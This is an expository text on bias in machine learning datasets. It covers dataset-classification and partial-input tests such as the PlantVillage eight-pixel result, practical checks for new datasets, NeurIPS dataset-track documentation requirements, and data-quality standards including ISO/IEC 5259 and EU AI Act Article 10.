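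To measure differences in content alone, Saleknia and Sabokrou stopped training on dataset names. They turned each picture into a list of numbers using DINOv2, a self-supervised encoder of a kind that is relatively insensitive to camera and compression traces. They reduced each list to 20 numbers, used a standard algorithm to group the pictures into three clusters by similarity, and matched the clusters to the datasets in the way that gave the best score. Only 46.95 per cent of the pictures were in the cluster matched to their dataset, against 33.3 per cent by chance. With five datasets, the figure was 31.47 per cent against 20. The same procedure recovered 81.8 per cent of the labels in CIFAR-10, which has ten categories of object, so it can detect large differences in content.

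They also compared DataComp images with copies that a program had enlarged and sharpened. The content was identical, and clustering scored 50.01 per cent, about chance level for two groups. A simple classifier trained on the same DINOv2 numbers correctly distinguished originals from copies 76.61 per cent of the time. The encoder's output therefore still contained the trace, but the trace did not determine how the images clustered.

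### The limits of clustering

The clustering result depends on which pictures the encoder represents as similar. Saleknia and Sabokrou acknowledge this and note that fields such as medical imaging may have no encoder good enough for the method. Nearly all of their analysis relies on DINOv2. Larger versions of it gave similar results, and one encoder of a different design reached 47.34 per cent. DINOv2 was trained on ordinary web images, so it may miss a difference that is rare in such images, and the clustering would miss it too.

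Clustering can also miss differences that the encoder does represent. Suppose one dataset contains wooden chairs and black dogs, and another contains metal chairs and brown dogs. Their contents are easy to tell apart, but an algorithm asked for two clusters will probably put the chairs in one and the dogs in the other. Half of each cluster will then come from each dataset, and the score will be 50 per cent, as if the datasets were identical. Asking for four clusters would solve the problem in this example. Saleknia and Sabokrou tried up to ten clusters on the real datasets and found no closer match with the sources. This is some reassurance, but ten is a small number for collections that cover thousands of subjects.

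### How much of the difference is content

*Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets* (2024) predates the challenge and provides better evidence on content. Zeng, Yin and Liu replaced the images in YFCC, CC and DataComp with descriptions or simplified versions and trained a new classifier on each kind of replacement.

| What the classifier received | Accuracy (chance is 33.3%) |
|---|---|
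| the original image | 82.0% |
| outlines of the objects | 73.2% |
| a map of which object type is where | 69.8% |
| a paragraph describing the image, written by a model | 66.1% |
| a new image, generated from a one-sentence description | 58.1% |
| the image's average colour | 48.5% |

A description contains no pixels, so resizing could affect it only by changing the describing model's output. Resolution is an even less likely explanation for the generated images' result, because a single generator made them all. Differences in content, including style and composition, must therefore be enough to reach an accuracy of around 60 per cent or more. Even average colour did slightly better than the clustering, partly because YFCC's pictures are darker. Calling the clustering result "near-chance" therefore understates how much the datasets differ in content.

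Classifiers trained on the original images probably overstate how much the datasets differ in content. Their accuracy was 82 to 87 per cent, compared with 66 per cent for classifiers trained on descriptions of the images. Some of that gap must come from visual content that a paragraph leaves out, and some from traces of processing. No experiment so far has separated the two. Zeng and colleagues thought the traces mattered less, because accuracy was still 77.4 per cent after they compressed and rebuilt each image with a neural network, but they did not test whether the marks of resizing survive that treatment.

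YFCC has many outdoor scenes, and DataComp has many products and logos, often on plain backgrounds. Saleknia and Sabokrou found the same themes among the pictures that their clustering had placed correctly, with people and indoor scenes prominent in CC. Zeng and colleagues trace these themes to collection. YFCC's pictures come from Flickr, which people use for personal photographs and landscapes, while the makers of DataComp kept images that resembled those in ImageNet, which tend to show one object at a time. Collectors can use this information to decide what to change, but they could not do so from the figure of 84.7 per cent alone.

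### When a trace matters

A dataset classifier will use any trace it can detect, because it is trained only to identify the source. A model trained for another purpose is likely to use a trace only if the trace predicts the labels, as the darkness of the images did in the two-hospital example.

Stojnić and colleagues tested how an association between camera settings and subject affects object recognition. They drew three sets of 6.4 million captioned web images in which the association was weakened, natural or strengthened (Cramér's V of 0.166, 0.255 and 0.396, respectively). Camera differences interfered more with recognition in networks trained on stronger associations, and the network trained on the weakest association recognised objects best.

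In a network trained on ordinary ImageNet pictures, the early layers contained a lot of information about compression, but the later layers, which determine the answer, contained less. In a network trained on pictures whose compression matched their category, the information increased from layer to layer. Finding a trace somewhere in a model is therefore weak evidence that the model's answers depend on that trace.

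### The same test on text

Formatting can reveal which dataset a text came from. Mansour and Heckel studied C4, FineWeb and RefinedWeb, which all come from Common Crawl and went through similar filters. A language model trained to tell them apart identified the source of a passage 74.8 per cent of the time, against 33.3 per cent by chance. When the choice was only between C4 and FineWeb, the model was right about 87 per cent of the time, while two machine learning researchers averaged 63 per cent.

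Layout accounted for much of the difference. When Mansour and Heckel removed line breaks, bullet points and similar marks, accuracy on C4 and FineWeb fell to 72.4 per cent. A classifier that received only the number of times each word appeared in a passage still scored 63.45 per cent, so the vocabulary differed too. DCLM-Baseline was especially easy to recognise because the program that extracted its text from web pages often put blank lines between sentences. A model trained on that dataset may reproduce the blank lines, even though no one chose them as a way of selecting text.

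### Training on one dataset and testing on another

A cross-dataset test requires two datasets with the same labels. A team trains one model on each, using the same method and number of examples, and tests both models on both datasets. If the model trained on dataset A does much worse on dataset B's test items than the model trained on B, the training data in A lacks something needed for those items.

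Torralba and Efros trained models to find images containing cars, using six datasets. They scored each model by how consistently it ranked images with cars above images without, on a scale up to 100. The average score was 53.4 when training and test images came from the same dataset, and 27.5 when they came from different ones. Performance also depended on each dataset's examples of things other than cars. In a related test, models had to locate cars within images. When the researchers added examples of other things from all six datasets, performance fell by 16 to 20 per cent for three of the datasets.

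Comparing a model's scores on different test sets can be misleading, because some tests are easier. A model trained on ImageNet to find images with people scored 20.7 on ImageNet's own test and averaged 33.9 on the other five, because two of those five were easy. Comparing different models on the same test set avoids this problem. The ImageNet model scored 76.7 on Caltech-101, far higher than on its own test, but the model trained on Caltech-101 scored 99.6 there.

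The researchers also used cross-dataset tests to measure how useful examples from one dataset are for another. For recognising cars in the PASCAL dataset, one example from another dataset, LabelMe, was worth about a quarter of a PASCAL example. PASCAL had 1,250 examples, and a modest improvement would have taken about ten times as many, or an estimated 50,000 examples from LabelMe.

Newer datasets still show such losses. Mansour and Heckel trained small language models on seven web datasets and measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. On DCLM-Baseline's text, the model trained on that dataset scored 32.3 and the one trained on C4 scored 54.8. A model trained on equal parts of all seven, with no more text in total, scored 33.4. It also beat every single-dataset model on two outside collections of text. Liu and He got a similar result with images, where a mixture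 of six datasets gave the best average. Mixing sources seems to be an easy way to improve results, provided each source supplies every label.

A model's accuracy can drop when it is tested on a different dataset even if neither dataset is biased. The datasets may use different definitions of "car" or be meant to represent different populations, or one test set may contain harder pictures, as ImageNet-v2 did. A model can also do well on both datasets because they share a bias.

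### Eight pixels from PlantVillage

A cross-dataset test first raised doubts about PlantVillage, the most widely used dataset of plant diseases. It has 54,305 photographs of single leaves from 14 crops, with 38 labels such as "potato, late blight" or "apple, healthy". The photographers laid each leaf on a grey or black background and took its picture outdoors with one camera, on sunny or cloudy days. Many models have scored above 98 per cent on the dataset. Noyan (2022), in *Uncovering bias in the PlantVillage dataset*, cites an early model by Mohanty and colleagues that scored 99 per cent on PlantVillage but 31 per cent on pictures from other online sources. Mohanty and colleagues thought more, and more varied, images would solve the problem, but Noyan suspected a systematic error.

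Noyan reduced each photograph to eight pixels, four from the corners and four from the middles of the sides, which contain no information about the leaf. A standard classifier trained on these pixels predicted the right label 49.0 per cent of the time. As a control, Noyan did the same with MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits on plain backgrounds, and the classifier was right 11.7 per cent of the time, close to the 10 per cent expected by chance.

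A forest in the background is a clue that an animal is a deer, but a grey sheet behind a leaf has no natural connection with potato blight, so the light, the exposure or the sheet itself must have varied with the label. This could happen if the photographers shot all the leaves with one disease on a cloudy afternoon and all those with another on a sunny morning, though Noyan does not trace the cause to particular sessions.

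Noyan compares the 49.0 per cent accuracy from eight pixels with a chance level of 2.6 per cent, which assumes that the 38 labels are equally common. But diseased orange leaves make up about a tenth of the pictures, so a model that always gave that label would be right about 10 per cent of the time. The eight-pixel model still did far better than this. Mohanty and colleagues had removed the backgrounds and lost less than 1 per cent of their accuracy. Noyan objected that this may not remove the bias, because the same light falls on the leaf as on the background. In a second experiment, Noyan tried to predict the label from the picture's blurriness alone, and was right 11.7 per cent of the time with whole pictures and 10.0 per cent with just the leaf. The objection is sound, but these results are too close to the 10 per cent baseline to give it much support.

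The eight-pixel test shows that PlantVillage contains an easy shortcut, but it doesn't show that the successful models used it. They did almost as well without the background, so they must have used other information, which could be the disease or the light on the leaf. Their fall to 31 per cent on the other pictures makes the light more plausible, though those pictures probably differed from PlantVillage's in many ways.

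Adding data can make such a shortcut worse. Another team extended PlantVillage to 58 labels with photographs taken in fields. According to Noyan, 18 of the labels had only field photographs, 28 had only laboratory photographs and 12 had both. A model that recognises a laboratory background can therefore rule out 18 labels. Many researchers still use the original dataset. *Background Bias Assessment and Mitigation in Plant Disease Detection Using EfficientNet-B0* (2026) proposes testing every model on the whole picture, the leaf alone and the background alone. It presents its work as the first measurement of background bias in plant disease recognition, although Noyan published the eight-pixel result four years earlier.

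### Other ways to hide the content

Partial-input tests suit any task in which some part of the item should be useless by itself. One example is the classifiers that guessed SNLI's labels from only one of the two sentences. For images, *Identifying Bias in Deep Neural Networks Using Image Transforms* (Erukude, Joshi and Shamir, 2024) describes a procedure that cuts a blank square of 20 by 20 pixels from the same corner of every picture. In earlier work cited there, a network used such squares to identify the person in a set of face photographs 87.8 per cent of the time, against 3.57 per cent by chance. In Kvasir, a set of pictures from inside the digestive tract, accuracy was 30.75 per cent, against 12.5 per cent by chance. The effect was stronger in datasets photographed under controlled conditions than in those from the web, probably because photographers working under controlled conditions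 often take all the pictures of a subject in one session, so traces of the session reveal the subject.

Some images have no blank corner because tissue or scenery fills the frame. For these, Erukude and colleagues propose transforming the entire image, for instance by separating coarse patterns from fine ones. The transforms affect visible content and background traces differently, so changes in accuracy can show which one a network relied on. *Identifying bias in CNN image classification using image scrambling and transforms* (2025) adds scrambling to these methods. Scrambled images can still contain clues to their source. When Zeng and colleagues cut images into 16-by-16-pixel squares and shuffled them, networks could still identify the dataset almost as well as before.

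A partial input may also contain legitimate information. For example, water makes a boat more likely in real life as well as in the dataset. The team therefore has to decide in advance which parts of the input should be useless for predicting the label. This is easy when the background is a grey sheet but harder when it is a landscape.

### Checks for a new dataset

The following checks work on any set of labeled images, and those that take the least work come first. The team should choose its thresholds before running them, and should still compare the data with a figure from an outside source where one exists.

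1. Train a small model to predict the label from the file information alone: width, height, file type, compression setting and source. Compare its accuracy with that of always giving the most common label. If it does clearly better, collect the missing combinations, such as large pictures of a category that so far has only thumbnails.

2. Split the dataset at random into two pretend datasets and train a model to tell them apart. With 1,000 test images, the score should be within about 3 percentage points of 50 per cent. A higher score suggests a fault in the test itself, such as a program that saves the two halves differently.

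3. Run dataset classification between the dataset's own sources, and between the whole dataset and an older one. Then repeat it on images matched for original width, height and file type, with equal numbers of each combination from every source. Resizing everything to 224 pixels is not a substitute for matching, and saving all the files again in one format may leave marks of the earlier compression. If accuracy drops from 85 to 60 per cent after matching, file differences probably explain much of the original score, though the matched images may also be less varied in content.

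4. Replace the images with written descriptions from a single model and classify those. A high score points to differences in content, and the descriptions will often show what they are. The team can then decide whether the intended use justifies them.

5. Run a partial-input test on the background, a blank corner or whatever else should be useless. Do it once with a random split and once with different sessions, sites or photographers in training and testing. A score that is high only with the random split suggests that the model recognised the session.

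6. Train on each source and test on the others, comparing models on the same test set. Before blaming the collection for a loss, look at some of the errors by hand to see whether the sources define the labels differently.

7. Train the intended model, then alter the suspected trace in the test images while leaving the subject alone. Shrink and re-enlarge the pictures, save them with another compression setting, or put the same leaf on a different background. If many answers change, the model depends on the trace and the team should collect new data that breaks the link with the label.

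## What conference reviewers check in a dataset

Researchers who publish a dataset usually submit a paper about it to a conference, where a few reviewers recommend acceptance or rejection. Reviewers could run several of the checks above before anyone else uses the data, but they mainly assess the authors' description of it. Mikołajczyk-Bareła and Grochowski claimed, without citing a study, that a dataset can meet a top conference's requirements and still be biased. NeurIPS is the best place to test that claim because it set up a separate track for dataset papers in 2021 and has since published its rules and surveyed its authors and reviewers.

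Reviewers are used to looking for errors, but a biased dataset may not contain any. NeurIPS's *Reflecting on the 2025 Review Process from the Datasets and Benchmarks Chairs* (2025) says that dataset papers are less often "technically incorrect" than papers about methods, and that judging a dataset's merit can be highly subjective. For example, a collection of litter photographs taken mostly in Britain may have sharp pictures and accurate labels, and it misleads only people who take it for a sample of the world's streets. If the paper never states what the photographs should represent, a reviewer has little to object to.

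### The missing countries in LAION-5B

In 2022 the track accepted LAION-5B, a collection of several billion captioned web images. Wu, Ajmani and colleagues (2024), in *A Systematic Review of NeurIPS Dataset Management Practices*, mention that it supplies links instead of images, so a reviewer who wanted to see the images had to follow the links.

Four years later, Basu and colleagues found that Re-LAION, a cleaned release of the same collection, under-represented about a third of countries on average. The release leaves out links to suspected child abuse images, but these were too few to affect the result.

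A reviewer could hardly have found the geographic skew by browsing. Many captions name no place, so reading 100 of them would have revealed the location of only about 43 pictures, too few to compare some 200 countries. Reviewers might have suspected a skew, since Shankar and colleagues had found one in older web datasets in 2017, but they had no figures for this dataset. The skew counts as collection bias if a company trains an image generator for users everywhere, but perhaps not if a researcher wants to study what English-language websites show.

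### Datasheets and Croissant files

Because reviewers can't easily find such problems in the data, conferences ask authors to describe how they made it. The best-known format is the *datasheet*, a structured document that records why and how a team made a dataset and what the dataset is suited for. *Datasheets for Datasets* borrowed the idea from the electronics industry, where manufacturers supply a specification sheet with each component. It contains 57 questions, by the count in *CroissantMiner* (Arda, Yavuz and colleagues, 2026). They cover topics from the motive for making the dataset to its maintenance, including how the team drew its sample and over what period it collected the data. Authors answer in prose, so software can't easily compare their answers.

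Croissant is a format for describing datasets to software. Al Attrach, Fani and colleagues (2026) explain in *Croissant Baker* that a Croissant file has four parts. The first gives the dataset's name, licence and creators, and the second lists its files. The third describes the structure of the records, such as the name and type of each column, and the fourth marks which column holds the labels and which items are for training or testing. A program can use this information to load a dataset it has not loaded before. Arda and colleagues report that more than 700,000 datasets now have a Croissant file, mostly because data-hosting sites such as Hugging Face and Kaggle generate one automatically.

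Those websites can only fill in what can be inferred from the files. For the litter survey, a website could detect that one column contains dates and another contains street names, but not whether the surveyors chose the streets at random or photographed the ones near their office. That information belongs in Croissant's Responsible AI (RAI) extension, whose fields include the collection method, the collection period, known biases and limitations. Someone has to write these entries, and no major conference required them until 2026.

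### How the NeurIPS rules grew

*Datasheets Aren't Enough* (Winata, Anugraha and colleagues, 2025) traces the track's requirements up to 2025. The table summarises the main additions in each year, including 2026.

| Year | What authors newly had to supply |
|---|---|
| 2021 | documentation, a link to the data, a licence, and a plan for hosting and maintenance |
| 2022 | an explicit, valid licence and metadata in an established format |
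| 2023 | a statement of any use of large language models |
| 2024 | no major new documents, but selection became stricter |
| 2025 | a Croissant file, a lasting public host for the data, and a formal checklist |
| 2026 | the RAI fields in the Croissant file |

The track also became more selective. NeurIPS accepted 174 of 484 submissions to it (36 per cent) in 2021, but only 25.3 per cent of 1,820 in 2024, about the same proportion as in the main conference. This doesn't necessarily mean that reviewers checked more strictly for bias, since they may have rejected papers for being dull or badly written.

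Other conferences asked for less than NeurIPS did. According to Winata and colleagues, neither ICML nor ICLR, the other two leading general machine learning conferences, required a datasheet or checklist for dataset papers in 2025. The main computer vision conferences did not seem to promote them either. Language conferences encouraged authors to complete a datasheet but did not require one. Acceptance at most of these conferences is therefore probably weaker evidence that a dataset is sound than acceptance at NeurIPS.

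### What accepted papers leave out

In *The State of Data Curation at NeurIPS* (2024), Bhardwaj, Gujral and colleagues assessed the documentation of 60 datasets published in the NeurIPS Datasets and Benchmarks track between 2021 and 2023. They drew on the practice of archives and libraries to write 18 criteria, covering matters such as purpose, collection, representativeness, ethics and storage. Each criterion has a minimum standard, which a dataset passes or fails, and a higher standard of excellence. They used the first 30 datasets to refine the criteria and train their reviewers. In the final round, two reviewers scored each of the other 30, then compared their answers and discussed disagreements.

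The best-documented dataset in that round met 86 per cent of the minimum criteria, and the worst met 39 per cent, or seven of the 18. The median fell from 78 per cent for datasets published in 2021 to 67 per cent in 2022 and 61 per cent in 2023, although NeurIPS was adding requirements in those years.

The fall is uncertain because Bhardwaj and colleagues sampled only about ten datasets from each year. They conclude only that they found no sign of improvement. In their sample, the share of datasets with a datasheet or similar document dropped from 80 to 50 per cent. Wu and colleagues read every dataset paper from 2021 and 2022 and 80 of the 193 from 2023, and found datasheets in 48, 62 and 53 per cent respectively. This larger sample shows no steady decline, and it may understate the use of datasheets because Wu's team counted only those submitted with the paper.

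Two of the criteria also lowered every dataset's score. None of the 30 datasets came with an estimate of the environmental impact of making it or a statement of how its creators' backgrounds might have influenced their choices, so none could score above 89 per cent. Leaving out an environmental estimate doesn't make a sample any less fair, so the overall scores are a poor guide to collection bias.

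The result for collection alone is much better, with authors meeting the minimum standard for describing how they collected the data in 93 per cent of the assessments. But the reviewers were grading only the description. A team that wrote "we photographed the streets around our university at noon" would have described its collection clearly, even though its sample would be unsuitable for estimating how much litter a country has. That team could score higher than one that drew its sample carefully but described it poorly.

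Wu and colleagues looked more closely at where the data came from. In 136 of the 238 papers they reviewed, the authors had used data that someone else had already recorded. Many of these authors wrote that they had "collected", "exported" or "requested" the data, which left it unclear whether they had downloaded a finished file or scraped a website and cleaned up the result. Some also left out what they had removed by hand and by what criteria. A reader would need those details to work out whose writing was removed by the kinds of filter discussed earlier, such as C4's blocklist.

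The 72 papers whose authors gathered data themselves did better, generally describing the cameras, sensors or web forms at length. But 13 of the 41 papers that used crowd workers did not name the recruitment site. The site can matter, since Xu and Malkin suspected far more AI use among participants from Mechanical Turk than from Prolific.

These findings are compatible with the 93 per cent, because a paper can describe its data collection well enough to meet a minimum standard and still omit the step that introduced the bias. Wu and colleagues do not say how many papers had data of unclear origin, so their review shows that the problem occurs in accepted papers but not how common it is.

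Bhardwaj and colleagues propose that NeurIPS appoint a dedicated reviewer for each dataset's documentation. In their later rounds, each assessment took about an hour. The datasets track received 1,995 papers in 2025 and had 2,680 reviewers, so an extra hour per paper would add less than an hour to the average reviewer's work, though reviewers would also need training. One argument for common criteria is that acceptance depends partly on luck. Bhardwaj and colleagues cite a 2014 NeurIPS experiment in which a different committee would have chosen only half of the same papers. NeurIPS repeated the experiment in 2021 and got a consistent result. Neither experiment was specifically about datasets.

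### The first year of compulsory Croissant files

In 2025 every dataset paper had to include a Croissant file, which a program used to produce a short report for the reviewers. In the first round of submissions, 11.9 per cent lacked a licence and 4.9 per cent lacked a description of the dataset, but most of the accepted papers had the required entries by the end. The RAI fields, which cover collection and bias, were optional that year, and NeurIPS reports that few submissions included them. Authors therefore mostly supplied information that a hosting website could generate for them.

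After the decisions, NeurIPS surveyed the track's authors and reviewers. Of the 155 reviewers who answered, 77 per cent found the datasets easy to access and about 10 per cent had trouble, usually with broken links or very large files. Eleven per cent, or about 17 people, relied on the paper and did not look at the data directly. The true share could well be higher, because only about 6 per cent of the track's reviewers responded, and people who answer a voluntary survey about reviewing are probably more conscientious than those who ignore it.

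The survey does not show how carefully the other reviewers looked. Opening a few files will reveal broken images or absurd labels, but rarely selection bias. In the earlier example, 50 per cent of the population has a trait, but 52.5 per cent of the dataset has it. To distinguish that excess from chance, a reviewer would have to examine about 1,600 items drawn at random and know that the true figure is 50 per cent.

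Of the 851 authors who responded, 58 per cent agreed that the new requirements had made reviews fairer or more thorough, and 63 per cent thought that the rules on hosting and metadata had raised standards. Their opinions are some evidence that the process ran better, but authors are not well placed to know whether reviewers missed a bias in their data. NeurIPS acknowledged that the track still lacked a shared way to assess how well a dataset covers and represents its subject. It also found that its reviewers did not cover enough specialist fields, and a machine learning researcher may not know, for example, that a ruler in a picture of a mole often means that a doctor was already worried.

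### Statements about bias become compulsory

For 2026, NeurIPS renamed the track "Evaluations and Datasets" and made a minimum set of responsible AI (RAI) metadata fields compulsory. It can reject a paper that leaves them out. Vanschoren, Palla and colleagues, who ran the track that year, hoped the requirement would reduce misuse of datasets and misleading conclusions (*Responsible AI metadata requirements for the Evaluations and Datasets Track NeurIPS 2026*, 2026).

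The fields require authors to list known or suspected biases, including selection bias, and name the groups or situations that the data over- or under-represents. Authors must also state which real-world concept the data should measure and give evidence that it does so, which is close to what Zhao, Andrews and colleagues had recommended for claims of diversity. In another field, they report the collection period, the places covered and "any instruments or protocols used". The rule does not require authors to plan their collection, so a team that had no protocol can comply by describing what it did.

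The NeurIPS guidelines for 2026 tell reviewers to "scrutinize data collection and curation practices" and to check that the authors have adequately described limitations and known biases. An automated report shows whether each field has been filled in, but reviewers have to judge the content themselves. If they find placeholder text, they should report it to a more senior reviewer, and the paper may be rejected without further review. The guidelines also advise reviewers to reward authors for being open about limitations. Otherwise, a team that admits to a skewed sample could fare worse than one that doesn't mention it.

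NeurIPS rejected some papers before review because they clearly lacked a valid Croissant file, but it does not say how many. It does not appear to have published figures on how many 2026 submissions completed the RAI fields, or how well they did so. Decisions came out only in late September.

The closest evidence is about what authors tend to write when they aren't given these fields to fill in. Arda and colleagues gathered the papers for 602 datasets, mostly ones frequently downloaded from Hugging Face, and had a language model fill in a Croissant file from each paper's text. For 102 of the papers, at least three people checked every entry against the paper.

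| Information | In the 102 checked papers | In the other 500 |
|---|---|---|
| How the team collected the data | 100% | 99% |
| Limitations | 95% | 90% |
| Known biases | 74% | 49% |
| When the team collected the data | 26% | 21% |

The figures for the 500 unchecked papers are less reliable, because the language models in the study tended to fill in fields that a paper did not cover. Nearly every paper described how its authors collected the data, but only about a quarter gave the dates. Dates can be important, and they helped explain the white strips in the mammography dataset. The compulsory fields should make this omission less common.

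Arda and colleagues also released their system as a tool that drafts these entries for authors to correct. The best version scored 0.709 out of 1, and they advise against using it unsupervised. The drafts can save time, but the tool takes its answers from the paper, so it can't identify a bias the paper doesn't mention. If many authors accept the drafts unchanged, the completed entries will give reviewers no new information.

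### Data journals do worse

NeurIPS compares well with scientific journals that specialise in describing datasets. In *On the Readiness of Scientific Data Papers*, Giner-Miguelez, Gómez and Cabot (2024) examined 4,041 papers from two such journals, *Scientific Data* and *Data in Brief*, and 232 dataset papers from the first three years of the NeurIPS track. They used a system based on a language model to identify which kinds of information each paper contained.

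| Information in the paper | Data journals | NeurIPS track |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on how far the data generalises | 8.14% | 65.08% |
| Bias, privacy and other social concerns | 12.35% | 58.36% |
| Plans for maintenance | 0.42% | 53.88% |
| Profile of the people the data describes | 64.15% | 37.6% |
| Profile of the team that collected the data | 3.91% | 2.59% |

The journal percentages for social concerns and for the profile of the people described cover only datasets about people. The journals did better on those profiles, probably because medical researchers routinely report their patients' age and sex.

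The difference on generalisation is too large to be measurement error, though subject matter may explain part of it, since the journals published many papers on genetics, chemistry and materials. Giner-Miguelez and colleagues attribute much of it to what each publisher asks for. The journals explicitly ask authors about recommended uses and sources, and over 96 per cent of their papers covered these. NeurIPS encouraged authors to fill in datasheets, which include questions about limits, and 91 per cent of its papers came with a datasheet or similar attachment. If this explanation is right, more authors will probably write about bias now that NeurIPS requires it. The explanation is incomplete, though, because datasheets also include questions about who collected the data, and hardly any NeurIPS authors described those people.

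The study counted any mention of a limit, however brief or vague. "Our data may not generalise to other settings" would presumably count, although it is true of every dataset. A climate dataset paper in one of the journals gives a more useful example. It warns that the dataset is unsuitable for analysing trends near the US borders because many weather stations there had not operated for the full period. Readers can act on this warning because it specifies the use, the region and the cause.

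### Whether documentation changes the data

None of these studies tested whether teams collect better data when they know they will have to document it, but there are reasons to expect some effect. The creators of datasheets wanted teams to read the questions before collecting data, and a team that expects to be asked which groups are missing may decide to recruit them. NeurIPS's *Croissant RAI Metadata Editor*, the online form for the compulsory fields, reminds authors that every dataset reflects choices about scope and collection method that limit where it can be used safely.

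But authors submit the form with the paper, when the data already exists. If the makers of the litter map had filled it in, they could have written that most users lived in Britain, and readers would have known not to compare Britain with India. The map itself could have changed only if someone had raised the question before the English-only launch. Bhardwaj and colleagues also cite research showing that teams tend to record what they decided but forget to record why, so a form completed months later may make the process look more orderly than it was.

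A form can also record only the biases that a dataset's creators know about. SNLI's creators could not have listed "nobody" and "sleeping" as signs of a contradiction, because no one had yet tried to predict the labels from only one sentence in each pair. A team that has never tested its data can honestly report almost no known biases, while a team that ran every available test may report a page of them, and readers could easily conclude that the second dataset is worse. One remedy would be to ask authors which tests they ran as well as what they found.

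A funder could measure the effect on collection by giving the questions to half of its new data projects before they start and to the other half at the end, then comparing the finished datasets with outside figures such as a census. The results from 2021 to 2023 suggest that simply adding requirements would have little effect, since the new rules did not noticeably improve even the documents.

### Scores in place of open questions

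Winata and colleagues argue that conferences should grade datasets as well as ask authors to describe them. They object that datasheets consist of open questions with no standard for a good answer, and that checklists reduce complicated matters to "yes", "no" or "not applicable". Reviewers with little time then judge datasets by what they can see quickly. Winata and colleagues mention anecdotes of papers rejected because the dataset was small or covered few languages, even though a small dataset may be enough for its purpose and a huge one may not. If reviewers do reward size, they encourage teams to gather as much data as possible from the most convenient source.

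Winata and colleagues propose DataRubrics, a set of rubrics for grading a dataset on ten aspects, including where the data came from, who labeled it, how the team checked its quality, how new it is and whether others could reproduce it. Each rubric defines the possible grades. A person or a language model can apply the rubrics, and Winata and colleagues tried both on conference papers. A conference with thousands of submissions could use a language model to give every reviewer a consistent summary. At NeurIPS, the organisers would have to produce the summaries, because the track's 2026 rules forbid reviewers from using language models.

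Grades would make papers easier to compare and show when a team wrote nothing about quality checks, but they would do less about collection bias. Winata and colleagues compare their scheme with older ones on aspects that include the variety of languages but not whether a sample represents its target population. The grader also works from the paper, as the reviewers in the study by Bhardwaj and colleagues did, so a well-described dataset with a skewed sample could get high marks.

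Croissant files could make it practical to test the data itself. A program can use a valid file to load a dataset, and NeurIPS already has a tool that tries to load each submitted dataset. The same tool could train a small model to predict the labels from file sizes alone, or from a few pixels at the edge of each image, and send reviewers the score. This test would have flagged PlantVillage, whose labels Noyan could often predict from eight background pixels. It would need a reliable record of which column holds the labels, and Al Attrach and colleagues found that websites sometimes generate incorrect or empty descriptions of a dataset's structure. It also would not have found the countries missing from LAION-5B, which has no labels to predict. Finding those took outside statistics and a separate research project, and NeurIPS now invites papers that audit existing datasets.

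## Published standards a collector can follow

At least one group had drafted a guideline for collecting machine learning data before Mikołajczyk-Bareła and Grochowski wrote in 2023 that no standardised one existed. In *Dataset Definition Standard (DDS)* (2020), Cappi, Chapdelaine and colleagues, who worked for transport and aerospace companies including the French railway operator SNCF, set out numbered recommendations for building datasets. They told teams to specify a dataset rigorously before acquiring any data, to collect it with equipment as close as possible to that of the finished system, and to check the result against the specification. This is a guideline for writing a collection protocol, although the group called it a work in progress and it has no official standing.

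*Artificial intelligence — Data quality for analytics and machine learning (ML)* (2024) is part of the ISO/IEC 5259 series of international standards. Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act sets legal requirements for data, and European standards bodies are drafting two documents to explain them. ETSI's *Development and identification of Data Quality Metrics* (2026) defines 18 measures. The STANDING Together recommendations (2024) cover health data.

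| Document | Issued by | Status | Whom it binds | What it asks for at collection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset Definition Standard | a French research institute with transport companies | first version, 2020 | nobody | a process and records |
| ISO/IEC 5259, parts 2 to 4 | the international standards bodies ISO and IEC | published in 2024 | nobody, unless a contract requires it | a process, records and a choice of measures |
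| AI Act, Article 10 | the European Union | law, applies from December 2027 or August 2028 | providers of high-risk AI systems | a process, records and thresholds without numbers |
| prEN 18284 (datasets) and prEN 18283 (bias) | the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC | still in development in October 2026 | nobody | a process and measures |
| ETSI TR 104 180 | ETSI, a European standards institute | published in May 2026 for information | nobody | measures, with a few example thresholds |
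| STANDING Together | an international group of health researchers | published in December 2024 | nobody | records |

The only binding document in the table does not yet apply.

### What the ISO/IEC series asks for

Part 3 of the series is a standard for managing data quality in organisations of every type and size. It requires a system for setting quality goals, meeting them and continually improving, but according to its scope statement, it "does not define a detailed process, methods or metrics". For each stage, including planning and acquisition, ISO/IEC (2024) lists "work products", the documents and other results that the stage should produce. It also covers verification, risk and the handling of changes.

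Standards of this kind improve record-keeping more reliably than they improve samples. A team that photographs litter only on the streets near its office could probably meet most of part 3 if it planned its collection that way, assessed the risks and recorded every change.

Part 4 describes the process stage by stage, from data requirements to disposal of the data. Planning and acquisition together take up only a page or two, while preparation takes about six and labeling has its own chapter. Serbia's standards body, ISS, in *Artificial intelligence* (2026), describes Part 2 as a data quality model with measures and guidance on reporting them. Users also need a threshold for acceptable quality, which standards bodies tend to leave them to set. For example, ISO's *Data quality part 220 sensor data quality measurement* explicitly excludes the values that would separate good sensor data from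 poor.

In May 2025 CEN adopted part 4 unchanged as a European standard. According to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the national standards bodies of 34 countries then had to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting standards of their own. Companies and researchers do not have to follow it. *中国牵头制定！这一国际标准成30余个欧洲国家重要技术参考* (2026), a November report by the Chinese news outlet Yicai, cites Chinese officials as saying that the standard, which Chinese experts led, has become an important technical reference for assessing AI compliance in more than 30 European countries. The number of countries is right, but following part 4 does not give a company a legal presumption of compliance with the AI Act.

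### Article 10 and its unfinished standards

Article 10 of the EU AI Act applies to the data behind "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or helps to diagnose disease. *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act* (Davenport, 2025) reproduces most of the article's text as of June 2025. Providers must manage their design choices, collection processes and the origin of their data. They must also state their assumptions about what the data "are supposed to measure and represent", which is the problem of constructs and proxies in legal terms. They must look for biases that could harm people's health, safety or rights, take measures against them, and identify gaps in the data.

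The article also requires the finished dataset to be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. These requirements depend on the system's intended purpose and on where and in what setting people will use it. A hiring tool for Portugal therefore needs data suited to Portuguese applicants, and a large dataset of American applicants may not be enough. The article gives no figure for how representative the data must be.

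These duties fall on the company that provides the system, not on a university that only publishes a dataset. But a company that wants to use the dataset will have to find out how the university collected it. If companies start refusing data that comes without collection records, the law could improve record-keeping even among collectors it doesn't cover.

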